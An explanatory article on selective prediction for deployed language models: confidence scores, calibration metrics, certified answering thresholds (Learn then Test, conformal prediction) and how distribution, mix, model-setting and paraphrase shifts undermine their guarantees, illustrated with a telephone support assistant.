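# Distribution shift and reliability monitoring for deployed language models

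## Confidence scores, abstention and what a shift does to them

A large language model will produce a fluent answer to nearly any question, whether or not the answer is true, so companies that use these models to answer customers often add a second step. Suppose a customer asks a telephone company's support assistant how long the refund window is. The model drafts a reply, and the system gives the draft a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. If the score passes a threshold, the customer sees the answer. Otherwise the question goes to a member of staff.

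This arrangement is called selective prediction, and withholding an answer is called abstention. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, gives three grounds for abstaining: the question may have no answer, answering may conflict with human values, or the model may have too little confidence in its answer. Selective prediction deals only with low confidence, leaving the other two grounds to other parts of the system.

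The telephone company chose the threshold using past questions with known answers (the calibration set), but customers then ask new ones. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to choose the threshold and the data the system receives in use. It can change the scores, the accuracy of the answers, or both, and most problems arise when the two do not change together.

### Where a confidence score comes from

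*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the available methods into four families, which differ in how much computation and model access they need.

The most direct way to score confidence is to multiply the probabilities the model assigns to each token it writes, which gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer. At 0.9 per token, a four-token answer has a probability of 0.66 and a forty-token answer about 0.015, though the model was equally sure at each step. The usual fix is to average the logarithms of the probabilities over the length of the answer. Some providers, however, return text without probabilities. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also points out that decoding settings and training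 on human preferences both distort token probabilities, and that different strings with the same meaning ("30 days", "thirty days") split the probability between them.

Stated confidence avoids the access problem because the developer just asks the model how sure it is, but the model's judgement of its answer can share the biases that produced the answer. Hu and colleagues cite the original tests on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, in which stated confidence exceeded actual accuracy for every model. They also describe how what models state can differ from what they do. A model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time will repeat the figure correctly but sample its own coin flips from probabilities that do not match it.

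A third approach is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. This too needs only text, though five samples take roughly five times as much compute as one. The level of agreement also depends on how the answers are sampled, and the coin example is a reason not to read "four out of five samples agree" as "80% likely to be right".

Finally, a developer who can run the model locally can train a probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden states (the lists of numbers the model computes internally as it processes text) and predicts whether the model's answer will be correct. Training a probe requires labelled examples, meaning questions on which someone has already marked the model's answers right or wrong. Kang and colleagues judge that trained methods tend to perform strongly on the task they learned but may transfer poorly to other domains,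 and that untrained methods are generally more robust to distribution shift. If that is right, the score that performs best on the calibration set may not be the best choice a year later.

### Entropy and semantic entropy

Confidence, in the sense that Hu and colleagues recommend, belongs to one specific answer. Uncertainty describes the spread over all the answers that the model might give. Entropy is the standard measure of that spread. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

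H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

H is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it is largest when every answer is equally likely.

Suppose the support assistant samples five replies to the refund question: "30 days", "Thirty days", "You have 30 days", "14 days" and "Two weeks". All five strings differ, so each has a share of 1/5 and the entropy is ln 5, or 1.61, the highest value that five samples can give. But the replies give only two different answers. Semantic entropy groups the replies that mean the same thing, usually by having a second model check whether they imply each other, and then computes entropy over the groups. Here the groups have shares of 3/5 and 2/5, so the semantic entropy is 0.67. It would be 0.50 if four of the five replies meant 30 days, and zero if all five did.

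Counting samples is the simplest way to get each group's share. Standard semantic entropy instead calculates each group's probability from the token probabilities, so it needs access to them.

Low entropy is evidence only that a model's answers agree, and a model can give the same wrong answer five times. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found many such cases when they ran Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. A large share of the questions had a semantic entropy of almost exactly zero. Entropy could not separate the correct answers from the false ones in this group, but a probe on the same model's hidden states often could.

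### Calibration and ranking

A good score can be good in two different ways, and abstention depends much more on one of them than on the other.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort n answers into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

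ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose 60 answers have confidence near 0.9 and 48 of them (80%) are right, while 40 answers have confidence near 0.6 and 24 of them (60%) are right. The first group is off by 0.1 and the second is exact, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The result depends somewhat on how one groups the answers.

The Brier score, which does not require grouping answers, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

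A threshold works well when right answers score higher than wrong ones, and neither number isolates this. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value of 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

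A confidence score can have one of these two properties without the other. Suppose a model gives ten answers, seven right and three wrong. Score A gives all ten a confidence of 0.70, so it is calibrated but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Score B gives the right answers 0.99 and the wrong ones 0.95, which separates them perfectly but is overconfident.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
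| ECE (all ten answers in one group) | 0 | 0.28 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Error rate if the system answers seven of the ten | 30% on average | 0% |

Score A is perfectly calibrated but useless for abstention, because it does not show which three answers to withhold. Score B is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 0.97 removes every error. Score A still has the better Brier score, which mixes calibration and ranking.

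The failures also differ in how easy they are to repair. An increasing function that maps 0.95 close to 0 and 0.99 close to 1 would recalibrate B. Such a function never changes the order of the scores, so it cannot help A. In the thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) explains more generally why calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors, by splitting the gap between a real selective predictor and a perfect one into five sources of error.

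### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

Suppose the support assistant receives 1,000 questions, answers 700 and sends the other 300 to staff. It gets 35 of its 700 answers wrong. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 70%. Its selective risk, the error rate among the answered questions, is 35/700, or 5%. If it had answered the other 300 as well, it would have got 145 of them wrong, for a total of 180 errors in 1,000, or 18%. Abstaining therefore cut the error rate from 18% to 5%, but it also sent staff 155 questions that the assistant would have answered correctly, which selective risk does not count.

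Moving the threshold trades coverage against selective risk. With a stricter threshold, the model might answer 400 questions with 8 errors (2%), and with a looser one, 900 with 108 errors (12%). Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve's position depends on the model's overall accuracy and the quality of the ranking, so changing the threshold only moves the model along the curve.

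Phillips and colleagues describe the usual way to choose a confidence threshold. The operator sets a target risk, say 5%, and takes the loosest threshold at which the error rate among answered questions in the calibration set is no higher than the target. Some methods add a statistical guarantee, which holds if later questions resemble the calibration set. Phillips and colleagues measure how far the realised risk on test questions lands from the target, averaged over targets between 5% and 30%, and call this the target calibration error. They prefer it to ECE because an operator cares about the error rate at the chosen threshold, not the match between confidence and accuracy across the whole scale.

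Phillips and colleagues show that a threshold can miss its target error rate even without a shift. For Ministral 8B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, no threshold on the entropy-based scores brought the error rate down to 15% or below unless the system answered almost nothing. When they set a strict target, the realised error rate stayed well above it. The cause is the cluster of confident errors described earlier. These wrong answers share the best score with right ones, so tightening the threshold cannot separate them. Adding the probe's prediction to the entropy score lowered the error rate that a threshold could reach. The combination usually helped across the three benchmarks, and the clearest exception was semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions.

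The better signal also varies by model. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe for Llama 3.2 3B (0.884 vs. 0.813) but a lower one for Qwen3 4B (0.844 vs. 0.888). All four models in the study have between 3 and 8 billion parameters and gave short answers, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to much larger systems. But the mechanism is not specific to small models, since it only requires a model to make the same mistake consistently.

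Models can also abstain without an outside threshold, by replying that they do not know, and the leading ones vary widely in how often they do. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct (wrong, partial or not attempted). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October 2026 rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a November rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. This rate differs from selective risk because its denominator excludes correct answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the remaining 42%, or about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions.

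### Three kinds of shift

Machine-learning theory describes a task by the questions that arrive, their correct answers, and the relation between the two, any of which can change.

Covariate shift is a change in the questions a model receives, while the correct answer to any given question stays the same. For example, a telephone company might start selling to small businesses, whose messages are longer and mention equipment that households never buy.

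In label shift, the mix of correct answers changes, but the kinds of questions that go with each answer stay the same. During a regional outage, for example, "there is a fault in your area" becomes the right reply to a third of all messages instead of one in a hundred, although customers with a fault write what they always have. A vague message such as "my internet is down", which used to mean a loose cable nine times in ten, now usually means the outage. A confidence score calibrated under the old mix is therefore wrong under the new one.

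Concept shift occurs when the correct answer to a question changes. For example, if a company cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14, customers still ask about refunds in the same words, but the old answer is now wrong.

Paraphrase is the clearest example of covariate shift, since it changes the wording of a question but, by definition, not the correct answer. An entity swap replaces the people, places or things in a question, e.g. one router model with another. This is also covariate shift, because the new question could always have been asked and its answer has not changed, though many swaps together can also alter the mix of answers. Swaps inside an accompanying document are a harder case, because if the document names a different person from the one in the training data, the correct answer to the same question changes too. Temporal drift, meaning change over time in what people ask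 or in which answers are correct, can involve all three kinds of shift at once. For example, a new product brings new questions and a different mix of answers, and a new policy makes old answers false.

### Three outcomes

The threshold only compares one number with another, so a shift affects the system only through the scores that new questions receive and how often the answers at each score are right. The table uses invented figures to compare shifts that reduce the model's accuracy equally but affect the scores differently. In each case, the model would make 300 errors if it answered all 1,000 questions, up from 180 before the shift, and the threshold stays the same.

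| | Questions answered | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong among the 300 highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 700 | 35 | 70% | 5% | 6 |
| Scores fall with accuracy | 420 | 21 | 42% | 5% | 10 |
| Scores stay, accuracy falls | 700 | 126 | 70% | 18% | 15 |
| Ranking breaks | 700 | 210 | 70% | 30% | 90 |

**Falling coverage.** In the second row, the questions that became harder for the model also received lower scores, so the system abstains more and risk stays at 5%. Staff now handle 580 questions instead of 300, which may be expensive, but customers see no more errors per answer than before, and anyone who counts the questions passed on can see that coverage has fallen. Designers of confidence scores hope for this behaviour, and there is some reason to expect it. Kang and colleagues attribute part of a model's uncertainty to mismatches between training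 data and the data in use. For example, a model trained mainly on English becomes highly uncertain in a language with little training text. But they also note that deep learning models can be confident and wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

**Silent failure.** In the third row, the error rate among answered questions has more than tripled, but the scores look the same as before. Coverage is still 70%, and average confidence shows nothing unusual. The scores still help somewhat to separate right answers from wrong ones. Only 15 of the 300 highest-scoring answers are wrong, so a stricter threshold would bring the risk back to 5%, at 30% coverage. But the scores give no sign that the threshold needs tightening, so somebody has to check a sample of answers against the truth.

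**Broken ranking.** In the last row, the score is unrelated to correctness. The error rate is 30% among the answered questions, the 300 highest-scoring questions and the questions passed to staff, and the AUROC is 0.5. Tightening the threshold reduces the number of errors only by reducing the number of answers, so the team needs a different score or a different model. In practice, the ranking usually breaks down only partially. A block of confident errors at the top of the scale, like the one behind the floor in Phillips and colleagues' results, is enough to make a strict target unattainable while the AUROC over all the questions still looks good.

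In the table, silent failure and broken ranking have the same effect on coverage, so telling them apart requires answers marked right or wrong. The two call for quite different responses.

With one exception, the kind of shift does not determine whether confidence scores fall along with accuracy. A paraphrase or an entity swap might lower the scores or leave them unchanged, and only experiments can show which. The exception is when a fact changes but the wording of the question and the model stay the same. Every score in the four families is computed from the question, the model and perhaps some random sampling, so the scores cannot reflect the changed fact and will vary only through sampling noise. The assistant that answered "30 days" with 0.95 confidence before the refund policy changed will give the same answer with the same confidence the day after, unless someone retrains the model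 or the system supplies the new policy along with the question.

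## How an answering threshold is set and when its guarantee fails

The usual rule for choosing a threshold relies on the error rate in the calibration set, which is only a sample. If a threshold's true error rate is slightly above 5%, its measured error rate will still be below 5% in almost half of all calibration sets. An operator who looks for the loosest threshold that passes will therefore often pick one that passed by luck.

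Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often this happens. They simulated a detector with 200 calibration cases and a 5% target, and the chosen threshold missed the target in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, found the same problem with language models that judge which of two summaries people would prefer. When a judge gave a verdict, it was supposed to have at least a 90% chance of agreeing with the human majority. With 500 calibration examples, thresholds set in the usual way missed this target in 21% to 52.5% of 1,000 random splits, depending on the judge model.

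To certify a threshold, the operator picks a target risk α and a failure probability δ. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration set will yield a threshold whose selective risk is at most α. Jung and colleagues certified thresholds at 90% confidence (δ = 0.1) for a cascade of three judges, and 90.8% of the runs met the target risk. The cascade gave a verdict on 55.7% of the pairs, close to the 57.7% that its strongest member, GPT-4 Turbo, judged alone with an uncertified threshold.

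### Certifying a threshold

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate, the hypothesis is that the threshold is unsafe, i.e. that its selective risk exceeds α, and the operator may use the threshold only if the calibration data reject this. For a confidence score, the procedure goes as follows:

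1. List the candidate thresholds from the strictest to the most permissive, before looking at the calibration data.
2. Take the strictest one. Count the calibration questions that the system would answer at this threshold (k) and the wrong answers among them (x).
3. From k and x, compute an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. If the bound is at most α, the threshold passes, so repeat the count and the bound for the next one. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

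The bound is the Clopper-Pearson upper bound. It is the error rate p at which the chance of seeing x errors or fewer in k answers is exactly δ:

Σᵢ₌₀ˣ C(k, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ = δ

C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of k. If the true error rate were higher than p, we would be too unlikely to see so few errors. The formula uses exact binomial probabilities, so it also works for small samples.

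Suppose the telephone company has 1,000 labelled questions, a target of 5% and a δ of 10%. The counts are invented but match the risk-coverage figures used earlier for the support assistant.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 3.2% | pass |
| 0.90 | 500 | 13 | 2.6% | 3.8% | pass |
| 0.85 | 600 | 21 | 3.5% | 4.7% | pass |
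| 0.80 | 650 | 27 | 4.2% | 5.3% | fail, stop |
| 0.75 | 700 | 35 | 5.0% | 6.2% | not tested |

The company sets the threshold at 0.85 and answers 60% of questions. Under the uncertified rule, it would have chosen 0.75, where the observed error rate is exactly 5%, and answered 70%, so the guarantee reduces coverage by ten percentage points in this case.

Stopping at the first failure keeps the total chance of returning an unsafe threshold at or below δ. Each test has up to a 10% chance of passing an unsafe threshold, so an operator who ran all five and used the most permissive pass would have five chances to be wrong. With the stopping rule, the procedure can return an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test. The probability of that is at most δ, however many candidates follow.

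At the strictest thresholds on the list, the model answers so few calibration questions that the bound is high even without any errors, so the procedure can stop at once with nothing certified. In their test on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds at which the model answered for fewer than 25 calibration images.

The operator can account for testing several thresholds in other ways. One is to divide δ by the number of candidates (the Bonferroni correction) and then use any threshold that passes, as Zhou and Wang do. Another is to choose the threshold on one part of the labelled data, freeze it, and certify it on the rest. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) splits the data this way for a system with two thresholds, one for whether the question has an answer and one for confidence in the answer. Splitting is convenient here because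 pairs of thresholds have no single order from strict to permissive, but it leaves fewer labels for the certificate.

An uncorrected search can break other guarantees too. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined a published method that controls risk on average over calibration sets and takes the loosest threshold that passes. They constructed an exact example, without any distribution shift, in which the method exceeds its risk target. Selective risk does not rise steadily as the threshold loosens, because each extra right answer lowers it and each extra wrong one raises it. A lucky run of right answers can therefore bring a permissive threshold back under the limit.

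### The cost in labels

If the system makes no errors on the k calibration questions it answers, the Clopper-Pearson formula reduces to (1 − p)ᵏ = δ. Certifying a target α then takes

k ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − α))

answered questions. At 90% confidence, this gives the following minimum numbers, with the requirement after a single error added for comparison.

| Target risk | Answered questions needed, no errors | With one error |
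|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 38 |
| 5% | 45 | 77 |
| 1% | 230 | 388 |

Halving the target roughly doubles the number of labels needed. The counts include only answered questions, so if the model answers 40% of traffic at a given threshold, the company would have to collect about 113 questions to get 45 answers. Zhou and Wang calculate that a Bonferroni correction for 200 candidate thresholds raises the minimum from 22 to 73 labels for a 10% target and from 45 to 149 for a 5% target.

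Collecting more labels does not remove the need to abstain. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a minimum abstention rate that holds for any score and any amount of calibration data. If a model is wrong on a share μ of all questions, and μ is above the target α, the system must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of them. The support assistant would be wrong on 18% of questions if it answered everything, so it must decline at least 13.7% to meet a 5% target. It would reach that minimum only if its score were good enough that all 137 answers withheld per 1,000 questions were wrong.

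Real scores are much further from the floor. Zhou and Wang also tested detectors that identify faulty machines by sound, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.65. The certified rules abstained on nearly everything at targets of 20% or less, while the uncertified rule kept answering and missed its target in up to 68% of splits. Refusing to certify is the right result for scores this weak, but an operator who needs some coverage may find it hard to accept.

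### Split conformal prediction

Papers on language models often use a different guarantee, which comes from split conformal prediction. This method returns a set of possible answers instead of deciding whether to answer, and it guarantees how often the set will contain the right one.

It begins with a nonconformity score, which is high when a candidate answer fits the model's output badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives the candidate. The operator computes this score for the correct answer to each of m calibration questions and sorts the results from low to high. The threshold is the score in position

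⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration questions and an α of 0.1, this is the 90th lowest score. For a new question, the set then includes every candidate whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the formula gives m + 1, the calibration set is too small, and the set includes every candidate.

This guarantees set coverage of at least 1 − α, so a set built with an α of 0.1 contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. It constrains the error rate among answered questions much less. Suppose the sets for 100 questions contain the right answer 90 times. For 60 questions, the set has a single member, which the system gives as its answer. For the other 40, the set has several members and the system abstains. All ten misses could fall among the 60 answered questions, for a selective risk of 16.7%. Set coverage would still be exactly 90%, because the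 larger sets for the 40 unanswered questions would all contain the right answer.

The guarantee for set coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, so a company with an unlucky calibration set may get less than 90% coverage for as long as it uses the resulting threshold. Learn-then-Test instead limits the chance of ending up with a bad threshold.

### Where the proofs use exchangeability

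Both guarantees hold regardless of the model's quality, but they require later questions to resemble the calibration questions. The basic assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration questions and the new question together would not change their joint distribution.

The proof for split conformal prediction relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the old and new scores does not change their joint distribution. When the new correct answer's score is ranked with the m old scores, it is therefore equally likely to land in any of the m + 1 positions. The prediction set contains the correct answer if that score ranks at or below position ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉, which has a probability of at least 1 − α. If new scores tend to be higher than old ones, the positions are not equally likely and the proof no longer applies.

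Learn-then-Test relies on a stronger assumption, that the questions are independent draws from one distribution, and uses it twice. First, the binomial formula treats each answered calibration question as a separate trial with the same chance of error. Suppose a single outage put forty near-identical messages into the calibration set. The assistant would get almost all of them right or almost all of them wrong, so they would provide little more information than one message, but the formula would count them as forty separate trials.

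The bound limits the error rate in the population that the calibration questions came from. It applies to the error rate customers see only if their questions come from the same population, and a distribution shift breaks that condition. The argument for stopping at the first failure still holds after a shift, since it requires only valid tests and an order chosen without looking at the calibration data, but the procedure would then be certifying the error rate on last year's questions rather than current ones.

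### A change of mix

A threshold can fail even when the system gives the same answers to the same questions with the same scores as before. Suppose that at the chosen threshold, the assistant answers 80% of easy questions with a risk of 4%, and 50% of hard questions with a risk of 20%. The overall selective risk weights each group by its share of the answered questions:

R = Σ wcr / Σ wc

where w is a group's share of traffic, c its coverage and r its selective risk. The table shows what happens when hard questions go from a tenth of the traffic to half.

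| Mix | Answered per 1,000 | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% easy, 10% hard | 770 | 39 | 77% | 5.0% |
| 50% easy, 50% hard | 650 | 66 | 65% | 10.2% |

The risk doubles, though nothing has changed within either group, because hard questions rise from 6% of the answered questions to 38% after the shift. Coverage also falls as the system abstains more, but not by enough to keep the risk from rising. An operator could easily mistake the drop in coverage for a sign that abstention is controlling the risk.

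In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of shift on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used ARC Challenge, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions, with a risk budget of 10% and a δ of 5%. The calibration set had equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, while the test set was 50% hard and 17% easy. They repeated the experiment on 500 random splits.

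| Model | Budget broken, one global threshold | Budget broken, one threshold per difficulty group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% of trials | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

The shift explains only some of the failures in the middle column. Without any shift, the global threshold still exceeded its budget in 9% to 11% of trials, about twice the 5% allowed. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions, but this is doubtful because the Clopper-Pearson bound becomes more conservative as the sample shrinks. The threshold search is a more likely cause, since their rule picks the loosest passing threshold out of 100 candidates without correcting for multiple testing. They also split a fixed pool of questions in half, so a calibration half with unusually few errors left a test half with unusually many. Even so, the shift had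 a large effect on Qwen, raising its failure rate from 11% to 47%. The typical overshoot was small, with an average risk of 9.9% under the shift.

A more serious objection is that Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by the same confidence score that the threshold uses, so a shift towards hard questions was by definition a shift towards low scores. They therefore repeated the test using a different model's score to define difficulty. The global threshold failed in 31% to 39% of trials and the group thresholds in 2% to 7%. The failure rate was lower than in the original test for Qwen but higher for the other two models, so the overlap between difficulty and score does not explain the result.

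Setting a separate threshold for each group works because the overall risk is a weighted average of the group risks, so if every group is within the budget, any mix of those groups is too. Gemma is the exception in the table because its scores rank its answers poorly, so even within a group, a threshold does little to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

However, every group needs its own labels. Salem and colleagues' full method arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from all questions at the top to a subject and difficulty level at the bottom. It divides δ among the groups so that all the guarantees hold at once. With five groups and a total δ of 5%, the model must answer 44 of a group's calibration questions without an error before a risk of at most 10% can be certified for that group. The method first checks each question against the threshold for its most specific group. If that group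 has no certified threshold, or the question fails it, the method tries a broader group.

This creates a mix shift inside the system, because the broader groups receive only the questions that the narrower groups did not answer, which are harder than average. Salem and colleagues therefore calibrate each broader group on those questions. In a test without traffic shift, the full method reduced violations from 11% to 0% for Qwen and from 9% to 0% for Llama. Coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama. About 11 of the 37 points that Qwen lost came from dividing δ, and the rest came from the stricter calibration.

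Group thresholds also protect only groups that the operator has identified and sampled. Zhou and Wang calibrated on three synthetic groups and tested on three others. Certified thresholds exceeded their budgets in 9% to 30% of trials, compared with at most 1% when all six groups were in both sets. Using the strictest group threshold mostly fixed this, but at a 10% target it reduced coverage from 62% to 2%. In a test of detectors of AI-generated images, a few hard groups caused nearly all the failures. A threshold with a 20% budget never failed when the test set included at most one of the three hardest image generators, and always failed when it included all three.

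A guarantee can still hold for new groups, though. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from one set of chatbots and tested them on answers from different chatbots. The judges still met their agreement target in more than 90% of runs, at every target from 70% to 90%, with somewhat lower coverage. New questions or sources affect the guarantee only if they change how often answers above the threshold are wrong. For these judges, a given confidence level apparently corresponded to about the same error rate whichever chatbot had written the answers.

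### A changed model

The system can also change while the traffic stays the same. Operators often quantize a model, storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory. They may also change its temperature, the number by which the model divides its raw scores before turning them into probabilities. A lower temperature concentrates more probability on the likeliest answers. If two possible answers have raw scores one point apart, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of 73% at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. With an answering threshold of 80%, the system would withhold the answer at temperature 1 and give it at temperature 0.5, although its preferred answer is the same.

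Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured how such changes affect prediction sets. They ran eight small language models on four benchmarks under 12 settings, combining three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. At each setting, they compared thresholds calibrated at that setting with thresholds calibrated at the other eleven, always targeting 90% set coverage.

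The largest average drop was on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, with the models running at 4-bit precision and temperature 0.5. Set coverage was 0.902 when the calibration and deployment settings matched. It averaged 0.639 when they did not, and 0.508 with the worst calibration setting. The questions were the same in every comparison, and nobody had retrained the models.

A change in temperature can cause this. Suppose the model's raw score for the right answer is two points below its score for the only other option, a wrong answer. The right answer then has a probability of 27% at temperature 2 but 1.8% at temperature 0.5. A threshold calibrated at temperature 2 might admit any answer with a probability of at least 10%. At temperature 0.5, the same threshold would exclude the right answer.

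The MMLU-Pro example is close to a worst case because nine of the eleven mismatched settings had a higher temperature than the one in use, and low temperatures were the most sensitive throughout the audit. With 4-bit precision and results averaged over all four temperatures in use, mean set coverage under a mismatch was 0.842. The other benchmarks also lost less at temperature 0.5, with means of 0.827 on CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and 0.863 on DBpedia-14 (sorting encyclopedia entries by topic). Some models on DBpedia-14 ended up above the 90% target, so a mismatch removes the guarantee, but coverage can then be above or below the target.

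One safe option is to calibrate at every setting and use the largest of the 12 thresholds. This restored the target in nearly every case but made the prediction sets larger. Pooling the calibration data from all settings worked less well, reaching only 0.686 in the MMLU-Pro example.

The audit concerns set coverage, but the same problem affects answering thresholds. A lower temperature usually raises the probability of the top answer, so more answers pass a fixed threshold, and some of the additional answers will be wrong. Salem and colleagues found in a separate test that changing the prompt template can also invalidate a threshold.

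A monitor therefore has to distinguish changes in the model from changes in the traffic. A monitor that only compares incoming questions with past ones will miss a new temperature setting, and one that only tracks confidence scores may detect a change but not its cause. A simple solution is to run a fixed set of questions through the live system at regular intervals. If the scores on these questions change by more than sampling noise, the system has changed. If only the scores on customers' questions change, the traffic has changed. Neither comparison will catch a changed fact, such as the shorter refund window.

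The distinction also determines how much work it takes to certify the threshold again. After a change of temperature or precision, the company can run its old calibration questions at the new setting and check the new answers against the correct answers it already has. If customers have started asking different questions, it has to collect and label new questions.

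## Rewording the question

Two customers with the same question will rarely word it the same way. The correct answer is the same for both, so ideally the assistant's reply and confidence score would be too. Whether they are depends on which text changes, and researchers use "paraphrase" for at least four different changes.

A customer might reword the question, asking "How many days do I have to send this back?" instead of "How long is the refund window?" A developer might edit the instruction template, the fixed text around every question, for example by adding "think step by step". If the model picks from a list of replies, someone might reword the options, so that "30 days" becomes "thirty days after purchase". The developer might also change the prompt used to get a confidence rating. Some benchmarks deliberately separate these changes. *RoParQ* (2025), for example, instructs its paraphrasing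 model to reword only the question, not the answer options.

Only the customer's rewording happens without the company's knowledge. The other three are edits to the system, so the company can test them before release. But a single edit can change the score of every question at once.

### Why wording changes the answers

A language model computes the probability of each next token from the exact tokens before it. Two sentences with the same meaning are different inputs, so the model's outputs match only to the extent that training has taught it to treat the sentences alike. If one phrasing of a question often appeared near the right answer in the training text and another rarely did, the model may answer the first correctly every time but answer the second inconsistently.

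Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, describe this as overfitting to particular strings of words. They define the model's answer distribution for a meaning c as the average over the m ways of phrasing it:

Q(c) = (1/m) × (Q(t₁) + Q(t₂) + … + Q(tₘ))

where Q(tᵢ) is the distribution of answers to phrasing tᵢ. Equal weights are a simplification, since customers use some phrasings far more than others. But the formula shows the problem with scoring a single phrasing. The score describes one term of the average, and that term can be much more concentrated than the average itself.

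In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), rewording science questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 percentage points. Stronger models lose less accuracy. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports how often a model gets the reworded question wrong after getting the original right. In one comparison, the rate is 26.2% for Llama 3 8B and 4.4% for GPT-4.1. Qwen3-14B's rate falls from 5.2% to 2.2% when it reasons before answering. Rewording also turns some wrong answers into right ones, which offsets part of the loss.

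The wording of answer options also affects their log-probabilities. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores each option by the most probable of several paraphrases, which raised the log-probabilities of right and wrong options by similar amounts. A threshold on raw log-probabilities would therefore accept more answers, both right and wrong, even if the ranking of the options hardly changed.

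### Calibrating on original questions, testing on reworded ones

A threshold can remain valid when accuracy falls, because the scores may fall too. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this for prediction sets. They took 10,000 multiple-choice questions from each of seven benchmarks, gave every question six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above", and used a language model for the rewording. They used 40% of the questions for training, 30% for calibration and 30% for testing, and set a target coverage of 90% for the prediction sets.

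In the normal setting, the calibration and test questions both have their original wording. In the fully reworded setting, both are paraphrases. In the semi-reworded setting, the calibration questions are originals and the test questions are paraphrases, so this is the only setting that breaks exchangeability. A company would face it if it calibrated on tidy archived questions and then received questions in its customers' own words.

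The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with split conformal prediction, with average set sizes in brackets. The general figures are averages over five benchmarks, and MedQA consists of medical exam questions.

| Score | Benchmarks | Normal | Fully reworded | Semi-reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability, one wording | General | 90.1% (2.27) | 90.5% (2.47) | 89.6% (2.38) |
| | MedQA | 90.5% (3.97) | 89.0% (4.35) | 85.0% (3.99) |
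| Raw probability, averaged over paraphrases | General | 90.4% (2.39) | 90.1% (2.45) | 86.9% (2.11) |
| | MedQA | 90.0% (4.05) | 88.8% (4.43) | 81.8% (3.72) |
| Paraphrase-aware score | General | 92.1% (1.46) | 90.5% (1.45) | 93.5% (1.57) |
| | MedQA | 91.7% (3.34) | 90.5% (3.52) | 90.8% (3.52) |

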